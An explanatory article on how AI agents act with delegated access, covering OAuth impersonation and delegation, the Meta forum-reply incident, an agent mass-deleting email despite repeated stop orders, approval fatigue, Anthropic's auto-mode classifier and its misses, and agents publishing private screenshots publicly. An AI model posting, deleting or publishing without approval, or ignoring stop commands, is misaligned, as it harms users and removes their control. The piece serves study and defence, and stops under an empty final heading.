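# How news reports of AI agent incidents at large companies differ from the permission failures behind them

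## How an AI agent comes to act with a person's access

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted a reply there without the engineer's approval, The Information reported. An employee acted on the advice, and for more than two hours engineers could access company and user data they weren't authorized to see, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

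Office software such as a forum, file store or database carries out a request when it comes with proof that the sender has the right to make it. A company that uses an AI agent has to give it such proof, which often comes from an employee's own account. What the agent can do then depends much more on the employee's access rights, and on how the company passes them to the agent, than on the wording of the employee's request.

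### What an agent is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as posting, editing files or running commands. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

Suppose an engineer whose login can read the company's forum and post to it asks an agent to analyse a question there. The agent software, an ordinary program, sends the language model the request and a description of the available tools. The model returns text that selects a tool, such as one that opens a forum thread. The program opens the thread and sends its contents to the model, which then selects another tool or returns an answer. This loop repeats until the model's output ends the task or the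 program's rules stop it.

The language model never logs in to anything itself. The surrounding program holds the credential, which is anything that proves to a system who is acting, such as a password, a login session, a key or a token. Kasselman and colleagues require this separation because text planted in a document could otherwise induce the model to disclose the credential. The separation keeps the credential from leaking but does not limit what the program does with it once the model has selected a tool, so a model that never sees the engineer's login can still cause a post under the engineer's name.

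Agents also differ from older software in how they take instructions. A click on a button marked "Post" leaves a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent has to infer how much authority the user meant to give it from sentences, documents, images or a forwarded email thread. "Have a look at this question and help out" could mean writing a private summary or posting a public answer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, treats this ambiguity as a main reason agents need new rules for access.

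### Four ways to hand over access

In the simplest arrangement, the agent works in a browser where the engineer is already logged in. Because the forum recognizes the session, it accepts whatever the agent sends through it. South warns that agents operating a screen this way bypass the controls companies have built for access by programs.

The agent may also get access through a key on the engineer's laptop, which is a long string that a service accepts in place of a login. Any program that can read the file containing the key can use it. Kasselman and colleagues advise against fixed keys for agents altogether because they don't identify who is using them, typically stay valid for a long time, and are hard for companies to replace.

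Companies also give people and programs access through roles, which are named bundles of access rights such as "forum moderator" or "database reader". An agent that runs under a role has every right in the bundle, including those unrelated to its current task. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a traditional role also cannot take account of circumstances such as the time of day or the device in use.

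The most deliberate of the four arrangements is OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize a program to act on an account without giving it the password. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the charter of the working group that maintains OAuth, gives the example of someone who keeps private pictures on a photo-sharing site and wants another company to print them. OAuth lets the printing company fetch the pictures without getting the customer's password or full control of the account.

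When an agent takes the place of the printing company, the agent software sends the engineer's browser to their company's login system, which the standard calls an authorization server. The engineer logs in, sees what access the agent is requesting and approves it. The server returns a code, and the agent software proves its own identity and exchanges the code for a token. A token is a string that lets its holder act within stated limits, usually for a limited time. One limit is the scope, the list of actions the token allows. In the forum case, the scope might contain only "read", or both "read" and "post".

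How often companies give agents their own identity is uncertain. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures from an earlier publication in which 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared keys. Other organizations let agents inherit employees' credentials. The percentages are best used as a rough indication that an agent with its own identity is still the exception.

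### Permitted, needed, approved and done

Four things can come apart once an agent holds a credential. In the forum case they come apart like this:

| | Meaning | In the forum case |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | What the systems will technically let the agent do with the credential it holds | Read any thread the engineer can read, and post |
| Needed | What the task requires the agent to be able to do | Read the thread with the question |
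| Approved | What the person or company responsible has agreed that the agent may do | Read the thread and report back to the engineer |
| Done | What the agent did | Read the thread and posted a reply |

The forum accepts the post because the credential allows posting. It has no information about the task or what the engineer intended. Unless an agent has obtained another credential or found a flaw in the software, everything it does is permitted by some system. The company's statement that the agent had valid access and the engineer's statement that nobody agreed to the post can therefore both be true.

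*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes similar distinctions in slightly different terms. A permission is a specific operation that policy allows, a grant is the part of a user's authority that the user passes to an agent for a task, and an approval is an explicit confirmation of a sensitive step. The paper also notes that success at the task does not show that the agent stayed within its grant. Even if the forum reply had been correct and helpful, it would still have been a post that nobody approved, although probably nobody would have investigated it.

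A written instruction is a weak control because it changes what is approved without changing what is permitted. If an engineer types "do not post anything without asking me," the credential still allows posting, so compliance depends on the model. A confirmation button in the agent's own window can have the same weakness. Kasselman and colleagues hold that a click there is not authorization by itself. The agent software has to turn the click into a grant from the authorization server, so that the system guarding the resource has something to check.

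Security engineers try to limit each person or program to the access its task needs, a rule called least privilege. The rule is easy to apply to the forum task, because the agent can use a token whose scope contains only "read". An attempt to post with that token would fail, whatever text the model produced.

Other tasks are harder, because nobody knows at the start what the agent will need. To analyse the question, it may have to search older threads, open a design document or run a test. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from company records. It can process the records on the company's own machines or send them to an outside service, and only the second plan requires permission to disclose them. The access the task needs therefore depends on a plan the agent chooses after it has received its access. Granting broad access at the start violates least privilege,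 but requesting access for each new step produces a stream of prompts. South expects users to face thousands of them and approve them by reflex.

A task can also require an action that the person has not approved. If the engineer had asked the agent to answer the question, the agent would have needed to post, but the engineer might still have wanted to read the draft first. A narrower token would not help, because the agent must be able to post. That case calls for an approval gate, a software check that blocks an action until a person approves it.

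A delegated-permission failure is harm an agent does with access it was given, because that access was too broad, unchecked, or used for the wrong purpose or person. One example is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for someone who is not entitled to it.

### Impersonation and delegation

In the forum case, the name on the post depends on whether the company chose impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the agent uses the user's own credential, or a token in the user's name alone, so systems cannot tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, the credential names both the user and the agent acting for that user.

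The distinction is older than today's agents. According to the IETF's history of the OAuth charter, the working group already had a token exchange standard among its milestones in January 2016. The resulting standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines both arrangements. Its intended uses include a service calling another service for a user, and an agent fits the same pattern.

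Impersonation works as follows in the forum case:

1. The engineer logs in, and the login system issues a token in the engineer's name.
2. The agent software sends this token to the login system and requests another for use at the forum.
3. The login system checks the token and returns a new one, again with only the engineer's name in it.
4. The agent software presents the new token to the forum together with the text of a reply.
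5. The forum finds that the engineer may post, publishes the reply and writes a line in its log.

An agent that works in the engineer's open browser session skips the exchange and reaches the same result. Reduced to the fields that matter here, the token from step 3 looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "engineer",
  "aud": "forum",
  "scope": "read post"
}
```

The "sub" field, short for subject, names the user. The "aud" field, short for audience, names the service that should accept the token, and "scope" lists the actions. A forum that logs the user and the action would write something like this:

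```
14:02:11  user=engineer  action=post  thread=881  result=allowed
```

Delegation changes the second step. The agent software now sends two tokens, one that represents the engineer and one that represents the agent itself. The engineer's token may contain a further field, "may_act", which names who is allowed to act for the engineer, and the login system can compare the agent's identity with it. If the checks succeed and the company's policy provides for it, the login system issues a token with both names:

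```
{
  "sub": "engineer",
  "act": { "sub": "forum-agent" },
  "aud": "forum",
  "scope": "read post"
}
```

The "act" field, short for actor, names the agent. The engineer remains the subject, because the agent is using the engineer's rights. The log line can now record both:

```
14:02:11  user=engineer  actor=forum-agent  action=post  thread=881  result=allowed
```

Under impersonation, an investigator who has only the forum's log cannot tell whether the agent or the engineer wrote the reply. The line would be identical if the engineer had typed the reply by hand at 14:02, because the forum never received the information that distinguishes the two cases. South describes this as the common situation, since services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own.

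The investigator may still find the answer outside the forum. The agent software may have kept a record of its tool calls, the laptop may show which program was running, and the engineer may remember. The login system may also have logged the exchange in step 2, though Jones and colleagues do not require any part of the system to detect that impersonation is taking place. The people whose conduct is in question control some of these sources. When a company says after an incident that a person made the mistake, or that the agent did, how well supported that statement is depends on which of these sources the company had.

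Many OAuth tokens carry a "client_id" field, which identifies the program that requested the token. Kasselman and colleagues use it to name the agent, while "sub" names the user. A service that logs "client_id" can distinguish the agent's posts from the engineer's even without "act". But South calls the identifier uninformative as an identity for an agent. Some systems let any program register for one without a link to a known developer or organization, and one identifier may cover every running copy of the same agent.

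A name in a token also does not appear in the log unless somebody has arranged to record it. Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum contents of an audit record, including the agent's identifier, the user it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. But Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems often capture isolated events without consistently representing who delegated what to whom, or what the user intended.

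Delegation is also useful before an incident, because a forum that receives both names can apply different rules to the agent and the engineer. For instance, it can let agents read but allow only people to post. Under impersonation, the forum can't distinguish between them because every request appears to come from the engineer.

An impersonation token can be safer than a delegation token if its scope is narrower, since a token's scope is separate from the names in it. Jones and colleagues note that a company can restrict impersonation to a few actions, a short period or a single use. An impersonation token with the scope "read" would have prevented the unwanted post. The delegation token above, with its scope of "read post", would have allowed it, though it would have left a better record. Neither log line shows whether the engineer approved the reply.

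### What a scope cannot express

OAuth's main protection against a misused token is a narrow scope, which Jones and colleagues recommend along with a short lifetime. But a scope lists actions, and several things that matter to the person granting access are hard to express that way.

A scope such as "read" does not specify the purpose of the access. The engineer wants the agent to read the thread in order to analyse it, but the scope equally allows the agent to read it in order to quote it somewhere else. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that a right to read a document need not include a right to transmit it. Kasselman and colleagues call the task the agent's mission and expect a planning step to translate it into access requests, but their draft does not specify how. This is a large omission for the user, because the mission is the only part the user has put into words.

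Scopes also don't specify who will read the result. The "aud" field identifies the service that should accept the token, not the people who will see the output. The "Post" scope allows a reply in a forum with five members as well as in one that the whole company reads. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. This is difficult when an agent works for a team in a shared channel whose members have different access rights, and South found no widely used protocol for such agents.

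Then there are chains. The forum agent might pass part of the work to a second agent that specializes in searching documents. RFC 8693 can represent this by placing one "act" field inside another:

```
"sub": "engineer",
"act": { "sub": "search-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "forum-agent" } }
```

The outer "act" names the agent now acting, and the inner one names the agent before it. Jones and colleagues provide the inner entries for information only. A service deciding whether to allow an action must consider the user and the current agent and ignore the earlier ones. A company therefore cannot use this field to enforce a rule such as "refuse any request that has passed through an outside agent". Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single handover well but lacks the means to manage a series of them. Ideally, each handover would pass on less access than the one before, which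 specialists call attenuation. A token exchange can produce a narrower token, but the standard leaves that choice to the company's policy.

Withdrawing access has the same problem. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a single event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the engineer cancels the original token, the tokens that agents have already obtained from it may keep working until they expire, unless the company has built a way to cancel those too.

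Even a plain list of actions can grant more than its author meant. Jones and colleagues explain that when a program requests several scopes for several services at once, the request covers every listed action at every listed service. Suppose an agent needs to read the company's wiki and post on the forum. If it requests "read" and "post" for both services together, it also requests the right to post on the wiki. Using two separate tokens would avoid this but would mean more work for the developer.

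Some of these limits come from habit more than from the standard. Each service defines its own scopes, so a forum could offer one that allows only a single reply in thread 881. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens, which fix the details of one operation, such as the amount of a payment, and can't be used for any other. Such a token would suit the forum reply once the engineer had read it. Ibrahim and Li doubt that this approach can cover agents in general, because an agent can take actions that nobody listed in advance. They propose limiting the resources an agent can reach and having a system check conditions at each request, for example that an agent may read an employee's mailbox only from inside the company network. These rules can specify where and when an agent may act, but a person usually still has to judge whether it is acting for the purpose the user had in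 mind.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The fields that record delegation have existed for years, but no finished standard specifies how AI agents in general should use them. Three organizations have done much of the public work on this question.

South's October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation calls for agents to act under authority delegated by users instead of impersonating them, and to remain identifiable as distinct from them. South considers existing OAuth methods adequate when an agent uses several tools inside one company while the user is present, which would include the forum case. The methods fall short when an agent works across companies, continues for hours after the user has left, or hands work to other agents. Microsoft, Okta and other vendors have begun to sell identity systems for agents, but South found that these work together only to a limited extent.

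In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. NIST published the concept paper on 5 February and accepted comments until 2 April. In its announcement, NIST (2026) asked how companies identify, authorize and audit agents, and how they secure non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot later deny an action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session description that still listed the demonstration as a planned project.

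The IETF has gone furthest towards a technical standard, by two routes. One is its group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), which deals with how running programs prove their identity to each other. Kasselman and colleagues argue that an agent is a running program like any other and needs few new protocols. Notes from the group's discussion of their draft on 3 June 2026, in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record broad support. They also record a complaint from one participant, Yaron Sheffer, that the draft resembled a "shopping list of standards" and left the relation between WIMSE and OAuth unclear. By September the group had adopted the work and replaced the draft with its own version. IETF drafts are works in progress that companies have no obligation to follow.

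The other route is the OAuth group, whose new charter took effect on 4 June 2026. The group's programme now includes, for the first time, authorization for automated agents that work on behalf of users, including across organizations. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that George Fletcher, a participant, counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the preceding six months and told the meeting that this was more than one person could read. Another participant, Bjorn Hjelm, objected that people were offering solutions before agreeing on the problem.

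Members of the group also disagree about whether the existing fields are enough. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) builds on the "act" field and finds that OAuth's token formats lack a consistent way to use it, which suggests that better rules for the present design would solve much of the problem. Fletcher wants a more capable mechanism than "sub" and "act" to represent agents. Dick Hardt, who is promoting a separate protocol called AAuth, doubts that OAuth is the right foundation and reported three deployments of AAuth. Pieter Kasselman told the same meeting that some improvements could be made to existing OAuth systems soon, but that changes requiring companies to replace their infrastructure could take nearly a decade.

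## When an agent posts without approval

An agent's act is unapproved if the systems permit it but nobody responsible has agreed to it, even if nobody has forbidden it. Going by the published facts, the reply that Meta's in-house agent posted in March 2026 was unapproved, because the engineer had asked for an analysis of a question but had not agreed to publish it.

After an agent acts without approval, security staff may find that every control worked as someone had configured it. This differs from a break-in, where somebody gets past a control, for instance with a stolen password or through a software flaw, and the company then has something to repair.

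Giving a bad answer is a separate fault from posting without approval. A bad answer causes harm only if a reader relies on it, and a chatbot with no tools can give one without posting or deleting anything. The Meta reply was both unapproved and wrong, which makes the incident easy to misread. Either fault could have occurred alone. For example, the engineer might have read the same wrong advice, found it convincing and approved the post.

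Sometimes nobody has approved even the agent's access. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes such a case, drawing on internal company posts. Muse is a personal agent that Meta released to consumers in September 2026. It reminded a Meta employee to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The employee wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to access push notifications on Android phones. Signal's encryption does not prevent this, because the phone has already decrypted any text it shows in a notification. If the colleague was right, Muse had access because of a default setting, not because the employee chose to grant it.

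### The Meta incident, link by link

The Information broke the story, working from internal Meta communications and an incident report. Most later accounts repeat its reporting, so several outlets agreeing on a detail may amount to one source. Two newsrooms obtained something of their own. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) carries statements from Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, and Meta confirmed the unapproved post directly for Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026). Together they support this sequence:

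1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, according to The Information.
2. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question. The Information likens the tool to OpenClaw, an open-source agent with few built-in limits. Clayton made the same comparison to The Verge and added that the tool ran "within a secure development environment".
3. The agent posted a reply in the forum without the engineer's approval. The Information reports this from the internal documents, and Meta confirmed it to Axios. The Verge adds that only the person who requested the reply should have seen it.
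4. The advice was wrong. Clayton acknowledged this to The Verge.
5. An employee acted on the advice. The Verge does not identify the employee, but Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, which relays The Information's report, says it was the person who had asked the question.
6. For almost two hours, employees could access company and user data without authorization, The Verge reports, crediting The Information.
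7. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale, according to The Verge.

The Verge and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* give the duration as nearly two hours, while ITPro gives it as more than two. All three draw on The Information, and nearly two hours is the better supported figure.

None of these accounts describes what the employee in the fifth link did. OODA Loop's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents* says only that the employee's actions inadvertently made massive amounts of data available to engineers. That description would fit a changed access setting, a code change, or data copied to the wrong place.

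It is also unclear how much harm followed. Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled", and Meta told Axios it had no evidence that any employee had accessed the data. Engadget cites a source who said there was also no sign that anyone had made the data public, but suggests this may have been luck. How reliable these assurances are depends on how completely Meta logs access to the data, which the company has not described.

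Two outlets indicate that the agent's post and the employee's change do not fully explain the breach. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report mentioned additional issues that led to the breach, without specifying them. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* instead cites an employee who told The Information that other security issues had contributed to the severity. The outlets disagree about where the information came from. If, for example, a faulty default had turned a small change into a large exposure, that default could matter more than anything the agent did.

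### Would a private reply have prevented the exposure?

If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer, the advice could have reached the asker only if the engineer passed it on. The engineer might have noticed the mistake or not used the answer. But the engineer might also have copied it into the forum, and the asker could have made the same change. The asker might even have trusted the advice more under a colleague's name and without an AI label. The Verge notes that it is unclear whether the engineer planned to post the answer publicly.

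Other changes would have broken the sequence at different points:

| Change | Effect on the unapproved post | Effect on the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the forum but cannot post | Prevents it | Prevents it unless the engineer passes on the advice |
| The agent's software holds each post until the engineer agrees | Prevents it | Prevents it only if the engineer spots the error or decides not to post |
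| The agent sends its answer privately to the asker | Turns it into an unapproved private message | Probably none |
| The agent gives correct advice | None | Prevents it, if the advice was the cause |
| A second person checks the asker's change before it takes effect | None | Prevents it if that person spots the error |

The agent could post the advice because it had access to the forum, but the exposure came from a change that a person made, presumably with their own access rights. A company that only took away the agent's right to post would still be open to the same accident the next time an employee followed bad advice from a colleague, a manual or a chatbot.

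Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, made a similar point to ITPro. He said the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach", only a person who trusted its output. He is right that the agent didn't need privileged access to the data, but it did need ordinary permission to post. Without that permission, its advice would have had to go through the engineer first.

### Meta's defence and the objections to it

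Meta does not dispute that the agent posted without approval, but it does dispute how much that explains the incident. Clayton told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that a person could have given the same wrong advice. A footer labeled the answer as coming from a bot, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that the employee knew this. Clayton said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks".

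The Verge objects that a person might have tested the advice further and used better judgment before sharing it. That isn't certain, since people often post untested advice on forums. But the engineer who ran the agent was best placed to check the advice and never got the chance.

The label is also weaker protection than Meta implies. It shows that software wrote the text, but not whether anyone read it before it appeared. Many people use AI to draft an answer and then check it, so a reader who sees an AI label on a colleague's thread may assume the colleague stands behind the answer. A footer saying nobody had reviewed the answer would have been a clearer warning.

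Clayton's statement that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response" is accurate about the data, but it omits that the agent published the response on a company forum without anyone's approval. By publishing it, the agent used a tool and changed what other people saw, while a chatbot that provides a response does only what the user asked.

The employee's mistake also doesn't explain why Meta's systems let one person acting on one forum reply open company and user data to unauthorized colleagues for nearly two hours. Companies expect employees to make mistakes and usually try to limit the damage a single mistake can do. The unspecified additional issues may be part of the explanation.

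### What Meta has not disclosed

Meta has not disclosed which credential the agent used, and the footer does not show it. The agent may have had its own account, or it may have posted through the engineer's account while the software added the footer.

The public record also doesn't show whether any approval gate existed. "Without approval" could mean that the tool had no gate, that the gate failed, that the engineer had switched it off, or that the agent reached the forum by a route the gate didn't cover. The wording of the engineer's request is also unknown. If the engineer asked the agent to "look into this question," the agent misread an ambiguous request, but if the engineer told it "do not post anything," it violated an explicit limit.

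Calling the incident a delegated-permission failure is therefore partly an inference. The post appeared on the forum, the tool was Meta's own, and no account mentions a stolen credential or a flaw in the forum's software. The most likely explanation is that the agent had permission to post that it did not need for the analysis, with no effective check on its use. This explanation would be wrong if a log showed that the agent had found and used a credential nobody had given it.

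### Why telling an agent to ask first can fail

A month earlier, Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, was using OpenClaw to sort through a personal inbox. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on a software weblog, Yue reported asking the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and telling it "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting email.

Yue's screenshot of the conversation runs from 6:00 to 6:03 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, then told it three times to stop, but it kept issuing commands. A note on one command described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue could not stop the agent by phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue ended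 the episode by killing all the processes on that machine.

The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent software compacts the earlier material into a shorter version to make room. If that version leaves out "don't action until I tell you to", the model continues without the instruction to wait.

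This is the user's own diagnosis, and there is no published log to check it against, but it fits how such software works. It explains only part of what happened, because the loss of the first instruction cannot account for the failure of three later ones. The software may have held Yue's new messages until the agent finished its current run, but there is no mention of this in the posts.

An approval gate would have put the consent rule in the agent software rather than in the text the model reads, so compaction could not have removed it. When the model selects a command that deletes email, the gate checks the command against a list of actions that need consent. If the command is on the list, the software holds it, shows it to the user and runs it only if the user agrees.

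A gate works only if it covers every route to the action. Yue's agent deleted email by running commands in a terminal, a text window for controlling the whole computer. A gate attached only to a tool named "delete email" would have missed those commands. The mail service can offer firmer protection by refusing any deletion that lacks a new grant of permission. This fits the view of Kasselman and colleagues that a click in the agent's own window is not authorization by itself. An even simpler solution for Yue's task would have been a credential that could read email but not delete it, since the agent only had to suggest deletions.

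Meta built a gate of this kind into Muse, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A separate system called Sentinel controls Muse's access to the internet and to connected services. When Muse suggests an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Users can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta executives told Axios that they did not want Muse to ask about every small action because they feared users would approve requests without thinking, as South also expects.

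### Why people wave approvals through

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asked all users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company calls the resulting loss of attention approval fatigue.

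Most permission prompts concern harmless commands that even a careful reader would approve, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

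The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to let software take over most of these approvals. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes did not change during it.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. An agent can delete data or read a password file while producing flawless code, and reviewing the code will not reveal it.

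Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Awareness may not cause the lapse, since people who use agents heavily probably see both more incidents and more prompts. Still, the finding gives little reason to think that warning employees about incidents will make them read prompts. Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample, and the developers described their own habits.

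Even a careful reader could not judge some approval prompts from what they show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and identifies the user's review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode", after "you only live once". In 31 cases, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script does to the user's files, which the prompt doesn't show.

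People do object when they can see what they are deciding. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people can also read a plan and compare it with what they wanted.

Approving the agent's forum reply at Meta would have been more like approving a plan than approving a terminal command. The engineer would have seen readable text and decided whether to post it, which should be enough to stop an unwanted post. Catching the technical error would have been harder, because the engineer would have had to do the analysis the agent was meant to spare them. If the engineer had approved the reply after a quick look, the wrong answer would still have been posted.

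### Handing approval to a classifier

Anthropic's response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, makes most approval decisions instead of a person. Some actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the current project, go ahead without it. The classifier checks the rest, including terminal commands and requests to outside services, and allows or blocks each one before it runs. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, except where users had already chosen another setting.

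Auto mode is aimed mainly at acts like those this section describes. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one case, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program's code) from a shared server. Another agent uploaded an engineer's login token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to an "overeager" model that took initiative in a way the user did not intend.

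Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions, the first of which is overeagerness. The second is an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. The third is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. The fourth is a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said it did not currently see this last cause in practice.

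The agent's forum reply at Meta looks like overeagerness, although no public information about the model's reasoning confirms this. The incident with Yue's inbox doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. If Yue's explanation is right, the model no longer had the instruction it violated, so the fault lay largely in how the software managed its record of the conversation.

The classifier treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. Under the same rule, a request to analyse a forum question would not authorize a public reply.

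The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so an agent cannot persuade the classifier with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person decides what to do.

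An agent inside Anthropic attempted something very similar to the Meta post. When it failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 taken from employees' ordinary work. It also let through 17% of dangerous actions, but that figure comes from only 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, about nine of which it missed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's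 instructions to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In the August study, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed. But these commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, and it is harder to judge whether a user has consented to an action that plausibly extends their request.

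Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Auto mode is a clear gain for people who already skip the permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it is arguably a step back for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

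## When an agent publishes private data with no attacker involved

An agent can leak data it is allowed to read if it copies that data from a place few people can see to a place more people can see.

Whether a copy does this depends on two sets of readers. Call the people who are allowed to read the original S, for source, and the people who can read the copy D, for destination. The copy stays within its original audience if everyone in D is also in S:

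D ⊆ S

If even one person who can read the copy isn't entitled to read the source, the copy is a leak unless somebody entitled to release the data has agreed to it, as a company does when it issues a press release. When an agent combines several sources, every reader of the result must be entitled to read all of them. A summary of a payroll file and a legal file, posted in a channel that the payroll and legal teams share, shows each team the other's data.

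Access systems don't normally test this condition, because each one controls access to a single place. The file store checks that the agent may read the file, the website checks that it may post, and neither has the other's list of readers. Both checks succeed if the agent uses the credential of an employee who may do both. Employees have the same two permissions, but companies rely on them to know what they may show to whom.

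Outsiders can exploit this gap with planted text. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the security firm Noma Labs did this to get GitHub's agent to post private code publicly. Agents have also published internal company screenshots without any outsider taking part, in a case the security firm Glow named PixelLeak.

### How the screenshots became public

GitHub stores each software project in a repository, which can be private or public. A developer proposes a code change by opening a pull request, a page where colleagues review the change. If the change affects how a screen looks, the reviewers want pictures from before and after. Each case in Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026, began when a developer asked an agent for this kind of evidence.

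People can drag a picture into the pull request in a browser. Coding agents usually work in a terminal, where GitHub's command-line program, gh, could add only text until September 2026. Some agents got around this by the following route:

| Step | Why the systems allow it | Who can see the pictures afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the changed screen and saves screenshots on the developer's laptop | The developer can open the screen | The developer |
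| The agent creates a public repository under the developer's username | Account holders can create public repositories | The developer |
| The agent uploads the screenshots there | The repository belongs to the developer | Everyone |
| The agent links to them from the private pull request | The developer can edit the pull request | Everyone, and reviewers now see them on the page |

The third step changes who can see the data, but the developer sees only the result of the fourth step, a private page with the requested pictures on it.

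At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent published screenshots that included a utility company's billing records, and they were still public when Glow contacted the manufacturer. In this case, even a private upload might have violated the condition, because a colleague who is allowed to review the billing screen's code isn't necessarily allowed to see a customer's bills. Filling the screen with invented data first would have protected the customer wherever the agent put the screenshots.

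Security teams were unlikely to notice. In 93% of cases, Glow found the images in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the part of GitHub that the company administers. Automated scanners search for passwords and keys in text, not in images. Some images were also attached to a release, a page for distributing finished software, and such attachments do not appear in the repository's list of files.

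### What the numbers cover

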